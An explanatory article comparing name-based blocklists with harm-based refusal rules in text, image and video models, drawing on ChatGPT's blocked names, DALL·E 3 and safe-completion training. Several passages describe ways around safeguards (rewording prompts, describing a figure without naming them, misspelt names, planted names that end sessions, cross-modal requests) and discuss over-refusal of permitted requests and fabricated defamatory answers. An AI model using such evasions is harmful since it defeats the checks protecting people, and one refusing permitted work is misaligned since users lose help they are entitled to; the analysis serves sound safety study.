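# Refusing by Name or Refusing by Harm: Two Designs for Safety Rules in Text, Image, Voice and Video Models

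## What each kind of rule looks at, and what it means to generalize

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech or video from a request, which is usually a written prompt but sometimes includes a photo or a recording. The same model can make a birthday card, a fake nude of a colleague or a false news photograph, so the companies that run these models set two basic kinds of rules on what to refuse. Under an *entity-based rule*, a model refuses a request because it concerns an identifiable person or a named entity, whatever the content. Under a *harm-based rule*, it refuses because of the kind of harm the output could cause, regardless of who is involved.

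OpenAI has tried both kinds of rule. DALL·E 3, its 2023 image model, blocked images of every public figure. About eighteen months later, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) why the company now preferred to target real-world harm. Jang argued that broad restrictions always feel safest but also prevent ordinary uses that nobody at the company had imagined.

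Many services run both kinds of rule side by side. Google Cloud publishes a table of the categories its image service blocks, which lists "Celebrity" alongside hate, violence and sexual content. The celebrity entry mentions only a photorealistic likeness and sets no condition on what the person is doing.

### The three rules in words and symbols

An entity-based rule runs on a *blocklist*, a list of names, faces or voices that trigger a refusal. The company can write the list itself. It can also keep an *opt-out list* of people who have asked to be on it, which leaves everyone else open to depiction. Jang favored opt-out lists for public figures because they spared OpenAI from deciding who was important enough to protect. Under *opt-in consent*, the model may depict only people who have agreed, which is logically equivalent to a blocklist of nearly everyone. According to OpenAI's *Creating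 with Sora safely* (2026), its video model Sora 2 had consent controls of this sort, in an app that has been unavailable since April 2026.

A harm-based rule needs categories and scores. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes a typical arrangement. The adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. Each filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. These ratings measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching may get a higher rating than one about a robot slashing, although most readers would find the slashing worse. On Google's cloud platform, the default method for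 Gemini also scores severity, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

A *combined rule* requires refusal when content involves both a real person and a particular kind of harm, often with an exception if the person has consented. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using someone's *likeness* (a recognizable face, body or voice) without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording might allow a labeled cartoon of a real person but would not allow a realistic fake photograph.

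Let x be a request together with any output it produces, P(x) the set of real people recognizable in x, and L the blocklist. For each harm category k, let sₖ(x) be the score and tₖ the threshold.

- Entity-based rule: refuse x if P(x) ∩ L is not empty, that is, if at least one person shown is on the list.
- Harm-based rule: refuse x if sₖ(x) ≥ tₖ for at least one category k.
- Combined rule: refuse x if some person in P(x) has not consented to x, and sₖ(x) ≥ uₖ for at least one category k.

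The combined rule has its own thresholds uₖ because a company may want to be stricter about real people. It might allow nude drawings of invented adults but refuse to draw a neighbor nude.

The combined rule needs both the person, which the harm-based formula omits, and the harm score, which the entity-based formula omits. It also needs to account for consent, which no prompt or picture reliably shows. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer reported having a signed license from the artist whose videos the service was meant to produce, but the filter blocked the requests anyway. A combined rule would have allowed them because of the license, provided Google had some way to check it. As a rough substitute, Google Cloud has an allowlist of projects exempt from the celebrity category for its video model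 Veo.

### Four requests

Suppose a service's name rule lists national politicians, its harm rule covers sexual images and false election evidence, and the service applies each rule alone. The rules would then give the following results for four requests.

| Request | Entity-based rule | Harm-based rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator playing the ukulele (listed person, harmless) | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
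| A nude image of a classmate (unlisted person, harmful) | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ballots in a bin (no person, harmful) | Allows | Refuses, if the test recognizes false evidence | Allows |
| A candidate in a hospital bed (innocuous content, harmful if taken as evidence) | Refuses, if the candidate is on the list | Refuses only if the test scores what viewers would believe | Depends on the same score, perhaps with a lower threshold |

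The standard argument against lists is that they block harmless pictures, like the one of the senator, and allow abusive ones, like the one of the classmate. The pictures of the ballots and the hospital bed are harder for a harm test, because nothing visible in them is objectionable and the harm comes from someone treating them as proof.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm, the risk from what an image enables rather than what it depicts. They sent 11 image generators 669 requests for images that would serve as harmful tools, such as fabricated evidence, imitation interfaces and false official notices. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and the highest refusal rate was 5.38%. They then ran five dedicated safety classifiers on 500 of the resulting images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. *Recall*, the share of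 actual violations that a check catches, ranged from 1.6% to 44%.

That result is stronger evidence against the classifiers than against the harm-based design. When Zhu and colleagues gave the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 a written policy covering the ten risk areas, recall on the same images rose to 62.6%. Recall reached 90.8% when they split the judgment into separate questions about whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial, whether the presentation supports it, and whether some context neutralizes it. The questions follow the list of harmful functions that the researchers used to write the requests, so the figure probably overstates the method's performance. Still, a harm test can cover the ballots in the bin if its designers include questions about deception.

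### The policy, the test and the place

When a service refuses a request, it is easy to confuse the policy, the test and the place where the test runs. The policy is the written statement of what users may not do. The test decides whether a request breaks the policy, and it can be a name match, a face match, a trained classifier, or a language model that reads the policy and gives a verdict. A *prompt check* runs before the model generates anything, and an *output check* runs on the finished text, image, audio or video before the user receives it. Between these checks, the model itself may refuse because of its training.

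A company can enforce a harm-based policy with a list of names, because a list is easy to apply and harm is hard to score. It can also make a test stricter without changing the policy. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts that touched on individuals' privacy through OpenAI's programming interface, but 88% through ChatGPT. The researchers guessed that OpenAI ran the same filters with stricter settings for the general public.

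Where a check runs matters because it determines what information the check has. Google Cloud distinguishes a refusal by the model, which usually comes with a sentence of explanation, from a block by an outside filter. Its celebrity category has one code for prompts and another for finished images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks. A language model screens the request, a monitor checks the text and pictures going into the image generator, and the same monitor checks the picture that comes out. A prompt check has only the user's words, which may be misleading, while an output check has the picture but may lack information about the user's purpose. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the classifier Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images when it received the image alone and 43% when it also received the prompt.

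### Four directions, and a cost

*Generalization* is how well a rule works on people, harms, wordings and media that its writers did not foresee.

The obvious weakness of a list is that it can miss people who have just become famous and those, such as a classmate, who never will be. A harm-based rule doesn't name people, so it doesn't need to change when someone new appears. Lists also match people they shouldn't. In a forum post titled *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer described asking an older Google model for a close-up of someone named John Smith, with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The service refused with a code that Google Cloud now lists under "Celebrity". This single complaint shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

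Good results on identity can also mislead. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) reports that one model's image generation had the highest safety rate on privacy leaks, 82.22%, but notes that the model may simply have been unable to draw recognizable individuals. If so, the score would fall with a more capable model even if the rules stayed the same.

For new harms, however, the list has the advantage. It blocks the image of the candidate in a hospital bed even though no one at the company anticipated that image. A harm test covers only the harms in its categories. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image classifier with three default policies, on explicit sexual content, dangerous content, and violence or gore, and the image of ballots in a bin doesn't clearly fit any of them. Users can write their own policies, but a classifier that accepts a new policy may not follow it. In *Towards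 Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that forbade a kiss, and then asked existing classifiers to apply each policy. QwenGuard-7B had scored 84.57 on the benchmark built around its own policy. Across the five policies it scored 32.76, below the 48.68 of a general-purpose model without that kind of safety training. ShieldGemma 2 scored 27.50.

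The test used only 62 pairs of images, and Piao and colleagues made the policies at both extremes deliberately odd, so a real change of policy would probably do less damage. Newer systems are meant to fix this weakness. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter that has more than 80 built-in risk types and lets operators replace the active rules while it runs. Someone still has to notice a new harm, but the filter can then cover it sooner.

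Rewording a prompt can get past either design when it relies on a prompt check. OpenAI's testers found this during *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its own rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes two kinds of workaround. Some prompts use harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden thing, which defeats a harm test on the prompt. Others describe a public figure without giving the name, which defeats a list of names.

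Training a model to refuse an unsafe concept does not necessarily stop it from drawing that concept when a request avoids the usual name. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can store a visual concept they cannot describe in words. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the points checked wrong when it reproduced famous film posters from memory, and 45% wrong when it described the same posters in text. In another experiment, a model whose safety training used only text refused to draw an unsafe concept when asked for it by its common name, but drew it when asked with an unrelated expression. An output check is less vulnerable to such rewording because the picture looks the same whatever the user typed.

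A new medium raises a similar difficulty. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that read both images and text, and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. When the text was benign and the image was harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded with models that also produce images. GPT-5 gave a violating result for 6.2% of text-to-text requests, 26.4% of text-to-image requests and 34.8% of requests to merge several pictures into one. The text and image requests came from different sets of scenarios, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap. The merging task used pictures that were harmless separately, so a filter that checks each input on its own would have little to detect.

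In principle, a list carries over to a new medium more easily, because the names stay the same. Google uses the same "Celebrity" category for images and video. But the company still needs a way to recognize the person in each medium, and names alone are not enough to identify a voice.

All four directions concern harm that gets through. Trying to stop it leads to *over-refusal*, which means refusing a request that the policy allows. Cheng and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that sound dangerous and tried them on five image systems, now old. Average refusal rates ranged from 2% to 51.7%. The systems that gave safe responses to more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. On illegal activities, however, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts (74%) than of their harmful counterparts (67%), which suggests that it was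 reacting to vocabulary.

These prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so refusal rates on ordinary traffic should be far lower. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses two separate sets of harmless prompts in its training data, one close to a specific harm and one of everyday requests, because a filter can do well on one set and badly on the other.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a rule catches, and with what drawbacks, depends heavily on how common each kind of request is. In the following example, 260 of 10,000 requests show people on the blocklist. That share is based on a trial of an early DALL·E 3, in which, according to OpenAI's system card, fewer than 2.6% of more than 100,000 requests produced images of public figures. The example's other numbers are invented.

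Suppose 13 of the 260 requests are harmful, along with 50 of the other requests. That makes 63 harmful requests and 9,937 harmless ones. The list blocks 95% of requests that show listed people. The harm test refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

The list catches 0.95 × 13, or about 12, harmful requests and refuses 0.95 × 247, or about 235, harmless ones. The harm test catches 0.90 × 63, or about 57, harmful requests and refuses 0.01 × 9,937, or about 99, harmless ones. So the harm test catches more than four times as many harmful requests and refuses less than half as many harmless ones. If their errors are independent, refusing whenever either one flags a request would catch about one more harmful request than the harm test alone and refuse about 232 more harmless ones.

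Better face recognition would not increase the share of the list's refusals that stop harmful requests. As long as the list blocks people regardless of content, that share equals the share of harmful requests among all requests showing listed people, here 13 in 260, or 5%. Raising the recognition rate from 95% to 100% would add refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same proportion.

In a different hypothetical mix, 60 of the 63 harmful requests are impersonations of listed people in innocuous words, like the candidate in the hospital bed, and only 3 are anything else. The harm test's recall drops to 20% on the impersonations, well inside the range that Zhu and colleagues measured for dedicated classifiers, but stays at 90% on the other three.

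| | Mixed harms: harmful caught (of 63) | Mixed harms: harmless refused | Mostly impersonation: harmful caught (of 63) | Mostly impersonation: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 12 | 235 | 57 | 190 |
| Harm test | 57 | 99 | 15 | 99 |
| Both, refusing if either objects | 58 | 332 | 60 | 287 |

The ranking reverses, and the list now stops almost four times as many harmful requests as the harm test. The list still refuses more harmless requests in total, but it now refuses only about 3 for each harmful request it stops, compared with nearly 7 for the harm test.

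The reversal depends on the 20% figure. To catch as many as the list, the harm test would need recall of about 90.5% on the innocuous impersonations, and the best method Zhu and colleagues tried reached 90.8% on their images. It also flagged none of 200 harmless images, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to roughly 1.5%, or about 149 wrongful refusals in this example. At those rates, the harm test would catch about as many harmful requests as the list and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones. But their benchmark centers on artifacts such as diagrams, interfaces and records, where the deception is often written on the image. A convincing photograph of a candidate in a hospital bed contains much less evidence that a harm test could use.

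## Text: ChatGPT's blocked names and the move to harm-based answers

Lists of blocked names are easiest to apply to text, because a program can search for a name without recognizing a face or judging what viewers will believe. In late 2024, users discovered that OpenAI's ChatGPT had such a list. It seems to have covered only a handful of people, but it shows how a rule based only on names works in practice. Less than a year later, OpenAI published a training method based on the harm in the model's answer, regardless of who is named.

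### The names that ended a conversation

In the last week of November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". They soon found five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, a CNBC anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat when a reporter typed Mayer's, Turley's or Zittrain's name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation. Zittrain wrote that the chatbot turned into "something as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death", as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he co-founded.

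The cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The filter was therefore a blocklist applied to the output. The best evidence is that the names caused no trouble for developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) also noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps. If OpenAI had trained the models to avoid these people, developers would have seen the refusals too.

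404 Media reported that ChatGPT also failed when users asked it to read Mayer's name from a backward spelling. This fits a filter that scans replies, because the prompt did not contain the name in its normal form but the reply would have. The filter may have scanned prompts too.

### What is known about the list and what is inferred

The link to a legal threat is clearest for Hood. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and that its reporters first saw the name break ChatGPT in mid-2023. *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a Techdirt reader had noticed the same thing about a month after Hood's threat.

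Turley's case is similar but involved no legal claim. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, set on a trip that never took place, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Turley wrote about it publicly, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had posted advice on using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to get a person's data deleted from ChatGPT. Techdirt's Mike Masnick inferred that OpenAI had blocked Scorza's name in response to his own deletion request.

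The explanation is weaker for the other names. Zittrain had not complained or asked for a block, and nobody has found a reason for the block on Faber's name. Masnick objected that Ars Technica claimed to know why OpenAI blocked these names when it was speculating like everyone else. Suing OpenAI did not always get a name blocked. Mark Walters had filed a defamation suit against the company in 2023, but ChatGPT wrote his name without difficulty when Ars Technica tried it.

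OpenAI confirmed few details about the blocked names. A spokesperson said ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, according to the Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The company also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. So at least one name seems to have entered the list because of a tool error rather than because someone at OpenAI had weighed a complaint.

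A privacy complaint from April 2024 suggests why a company might block a whole name over one false statement. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed it for an unnamed public figure, and the group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for Schrems, and OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, the company argued that it could not correct the data, and that it could block the data on prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him.

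That position follows from how language models work. They produce text by predicting likely words, and they don't store Schrems's birthday in a record that someone could correct. Retraining might make a false statement rarer without ruling it out. A filter on a person's name blocks false statements that include the name, but it also blocks all the true ones.

### How the block failed

The first problem was that many people share a name. OpenAI never said which David Mayer its tool had flagged. Some Reddit users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, though Ars Technica found no evidence for that theory. Another candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen militant on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the historian's family told the *New York Times* that this had thwarted his travel plans, frozen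 his payments and blocked his academic mail. The filter affected every David Mayer, whichever one had been flagged. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that when one user entered "David Mayer" as their own name, ChatGPT would not acknowledge it. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants to sort a class list with a David Mayer on it.

The filter also refused harmless requests about the person it was meant to cover. A student could not ask about Turley's legal scholarship, because the filter could not distinguish such questions from ones about the invented accusation. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley complained that OpenAI had defamed him and then deleted him, and he asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. Zittrain's case is more extreme because no false story about him had come to light, so as far as anyone knows, every refusal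 was an over-refusal.

Outsiders could also use the list to disrupt other people's use of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a listed name hidden in an image could end a session without the user knowing why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a listed name to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it. Planted text can trigger a harm-based filter too, but the attacker has to write something that looks harmful, while an ordinary name is enough to trigger a name filter.

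Finally, the list did not protect people who were not on it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to kill a third, as Fortune (2025) reported. None of this had happened. The story was more believable because it included his real hometown and the correct number and gender of his children, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. OpenAI could hardly have listed Holmen in advance, because nothing marked him as a likely victim until ChatGPT produced the story.

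Even the people on the list were only partly protected, because the filter did not cover products that developers built on the same models. In 2023 the *Washington Post* found that Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, was repeating the false claim about Turley, and a filter inside ChatGPT could not have prevented that.

### From blocked names to removal requests

OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer" by December 3, 2024. The other five names still produced errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, and the *New York Times* found the same for four of them a few days later. Those appear to be the last published tests, so it is unclear whether or when OpenAI unblocked the rest.

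By about May 2026, OpenAI had a public procedure for such complaints. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep particular personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. Applicants must prove their identity, link to the relevant chats and explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and whether the person was a child at the time. No single factor is decisive, and OpenAI may refuse the request.

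This is closer to a combined rule than to the old blocklist. The request has to concern both an identifiable person and a particular harm, and OpenAI is supposed to suppress the information rather than the name. A person also has to ask, whereas Zittrain ended up on the 2024 list without asking. But the page does not describe how OpenAI suppresses the information once it approves a request. OpenAI may still rely partly on a filter for the full name.

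Another weakness of the procedure, shared by every opt-out list, is that people have to discover the problem first. Holmen found the story about himself because he happened to ask. Someone whose employer or neighbor asks instead may never learn what ChatGPT wrote. A court decision can settle what is true, but OpenAI states that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so an applicant with little documentation may struggle to disprove a made-up claim.

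### Sorting text by harm

A harm-based design for text starts with a taxonomy, a written list of harm categories with a policy for each. A separate classifier can apply the policies, or developers can train the chatbot to reason about them before it answers.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, sorts about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic using a taxonomy with four broad categories.

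| Category | What it covers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | Unlawful activity, including cybercrime and biological or chemical weapons | 67.13% |
| Hate | Hateful or harassing content | 13.65% |
| Sensitive information | Leaks of personal data, harmful political influence, defamatory statements | 9.81% |
| Erotic | Harmful sexual content | 9.41% |

The complaints behind the name list were about privacy and defamation. The harm-based design treats both as kinds of content, under sensitive information, so the policy applies equally to a mayor and an unknown Norwegian. OpenAI's models must not help anyone locate or disclose other people's private or sensitive information. The company's usage policies cover impersonation under their likeness rule. Google's adjustable filters for Gemini divide harms differently, with a category for harassment but none specifically for defamation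 or private data.

A taxonomy does not stop a model from reacting to surface features. The best-known early test of this, XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Some of the safe prompts ask about public figures or the private details of fictional characters. Asking for a cartoon character's home address looks like a request for private data, but there is nobody to protect. A model that refuses has reacted to the form of the question or to a name, much as ChatGPT's filter did. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its standard instructions. XSTest is less informative today because developers have had years to train on prompts like these.

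### Judging the answer instead of the request

Until 2025, OpenAI mainly trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes safety depend too much on wording. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

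Their alternative, called *safe completions*, trains the model to produce the most helpful answer that stays within the policy. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which another model has consulted the written policy and then chosen one of three responses:

- answer directly, if the request is harmless
- give general information without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
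- refuse, with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if no part of the request can be met safely

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. One score, s, measures how well an answer follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another score, h, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful the answer is. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward r is the product of the two:

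r = h × s

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a bare refusal gets little reward. Suppose a user asks for a post accusing a named landlord of a crime, with convincing made-up details. Four possible answers might get the following rewards, based on invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the accusation with fabricated details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
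| Writes a post that hints at the crime | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Declines, and offers to draft a complaint based on what the user can document | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

The older method rewarded a model for correctly refusing, so both refusals would have counted as successes. With the newer method, the model learns to prefer the refusal that helps the user with a legitimate complaint.

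OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behavior. The test used to be whether a user requested advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but is now whether the response would meaningfully facilitate harm, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. The model may therefore describe common car theft methods in broad terms. Intent still matters when it is clear. If a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to provide even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

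### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Each model answered each of the roughly 9,000 prompts four times. A reasoning model then graded each answer as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

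In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, although it fell slightly on malicious prompts in the illicit category. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones, largely because the model gave explanations and alternatives instead of bare refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but its other improvements may explain part of that difference.

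The new method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The set included harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was as safe on these prompts as the one trained to refuse, and it scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

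OpenAI's automated grader applied OpenAI's own policies, so the human evaluation is a useful check. Outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing the policies or knowing which model wrote each answer.

| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
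| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness percentages exclude ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

Unlike in the image systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, safety and helpfulness did not move in opposite directions, which is the important result for over-refusal. A text model can give part of an answer, which those image systems mostly could not do. When a user's purpose is unclear, it can explain the general idea and leave out the dangerous details instead of answering in full or refusing outright. It is harder to deliver only part of an image, though OpenAI has since extended safe completions to image generation.

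Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring answers that were both compliant and more helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a more conservative method, in which the model refuses the same requests but is steered to include explanations and constructive alternatives. This would make mistaken refusals less frustrating for users, but not less frequent.

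### Why harmless questions can produce defamation

These results are encouraging for a design that ignores names, but they provide little evidence about the people on ChatGPT's list. Only about 880 of the 9,000 prompts concerned sensitive information, and defamation was one part of that category. The human reviewers looked only at illicit behavior.

A more basic difficulty is that the safe-completion experiments used prompts with some connection to a safety policy, and most of the danger came from what users wanted to do. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is an innocent question, and the harm was unintended and came from a false answer.

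The reward might not catch such an answer, because both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response. A fluent biography that invents a murder conviction would look helpful. It would also look safe unless the grader knew the conviction was invented, since the same text would be accurate and useful if it described a real murderer. A grader would face the same problem with the photograph of the candidate in a hospital bed.

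A harm-based policy could still reduce the risk by requiring the model to find a reliable source before it attributes a crime to a named person, and to say it does not know if it finds none. This rule would have covered Holmen even if no one at OpenAI had heard of him. It could still fail, because a model can misread a source or cite one that does not exist, as ChatGPT did with Turley.

### The case for a list

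A list of blocked names better protects someone whom a false statement has already harmed, because it can guarantee that ChatGPT will not repeat the statement alongside their name. A probabilistic safeguard can only make a repeat unlikely, and a popular service answers so many questions that even unlikely errors can happen.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions a year about a person, and its safeguards let a known falsehood through in one of every 1,000 answers on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one repeat within the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 lowers the chance to about 10%. That would be a great success by most engineering standards, but it may not satisfy someone who has demanded that the company stop repeating the falsehood.

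James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. He alleges that they falsely stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. His amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, alleges that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). These claims are unproven, but if they are accurate, whatever Google did after his warning failed to stop the false statements, and blocking his name in AI Overviews would have stopped them.

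Lists are also cheap. Masnick thought that blocking names might be the least costly way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, although he considered it neither sustainable nor sensible. Lists are easy to audit too, because each name gives a clear yes or no. Internet users worked out much of ChatGPT's list within days by typing in names. Nobody could map a harm-based policy so quickly, because its results vary with the wording and sometimes between attempts. However, users could not discover why each name was on the list. Publishing the reasons would have helped them understand, but it would also have drawn attention to the accusations that people wanted to suppress.

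The value of a guarantee depends on how much legal pressure companies face, which has diverged between Europe and the United States. European privacy regulators acted early. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and the service returned that April after OpenAI met the regulator's conditions (Fortune, 2023). In November 2024 the same regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

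In the United States, by contrast, defamation cases are advancing. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge let part of Keene's case proceed. Zittrain expects companies to argue that they cannot afford to run their models if they are liable for everything the models produce, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026). If courts reject that argument, companies will again be tempted to block the names of people who complain.

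However, the guarantee covers only a string of letters, so a false story that identifies Hood by his office and town could get through. It applies only in products that run the filter. A block can also hurt the person it protects, since blocking Keene's name would keep his books and television work out of Google's summaries.

A more precise filter would act only when Keene's name appeared with the claim that he is a murderer or a prisoner, leaving the rest of his life open to discussion. But the claim can be worded in countless ways, and the filter would need to recognize all of them while still allowing a sentence that reports the lawsuit. That again requires judging meaning, with the same risk of error that made a simple list appealing.

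## DALL·E 3: blocking every public figure

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it tried to block images of every public figure, whatever the picture showed. A filter that looks for names in text could not catch all of these images, because a picture of a senator rarely contains the senator's name, so OpenAI had to deal with faces as well. In 2025, it switched to harm rules and an opt-out list. The old system is still worth studying because OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, is the fullest published account of an entity-based design for images.

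### Four layers

DALL·E 3 accepted only text. In ChatGPT, users typed a request to GPT-4, the chatbot's language model, which wrote the prompt for the image model. OpenAI could therefore block a picture of a public figure at four points.

According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, ChatGPT's instructions told it not to create images of politicians or famous people and to suggest different images instead. A language model like ChatGPT can recognize a famous name that isn't on any list, but it may decide differently when someone rephrases the request.

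The second layer was a set of text blocklists, which OpenAI based on its work with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. Misspelling a name can get it past a blocklist that matches exact names, but the misspelled name often fails to produce the right face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open image models with the names of 1,269 public figures and slightly altered versions of those names. The actress Jodie Foster's name produced a recognizable likeness, while the altered version produced a stranger.

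If a request got past these two layers, ChatGPT could rewrite it. In one published example, the request was for North Korean leader Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt and shorts, playing the ukulele. ChatGPT replaced his name with "A political leader" and kept the other details. Like the safe completions that OpenAI later developed for text, rewriting gives the user something instead of a refusal. But the joke depends on Kim, so it is lost in the rewritten version.

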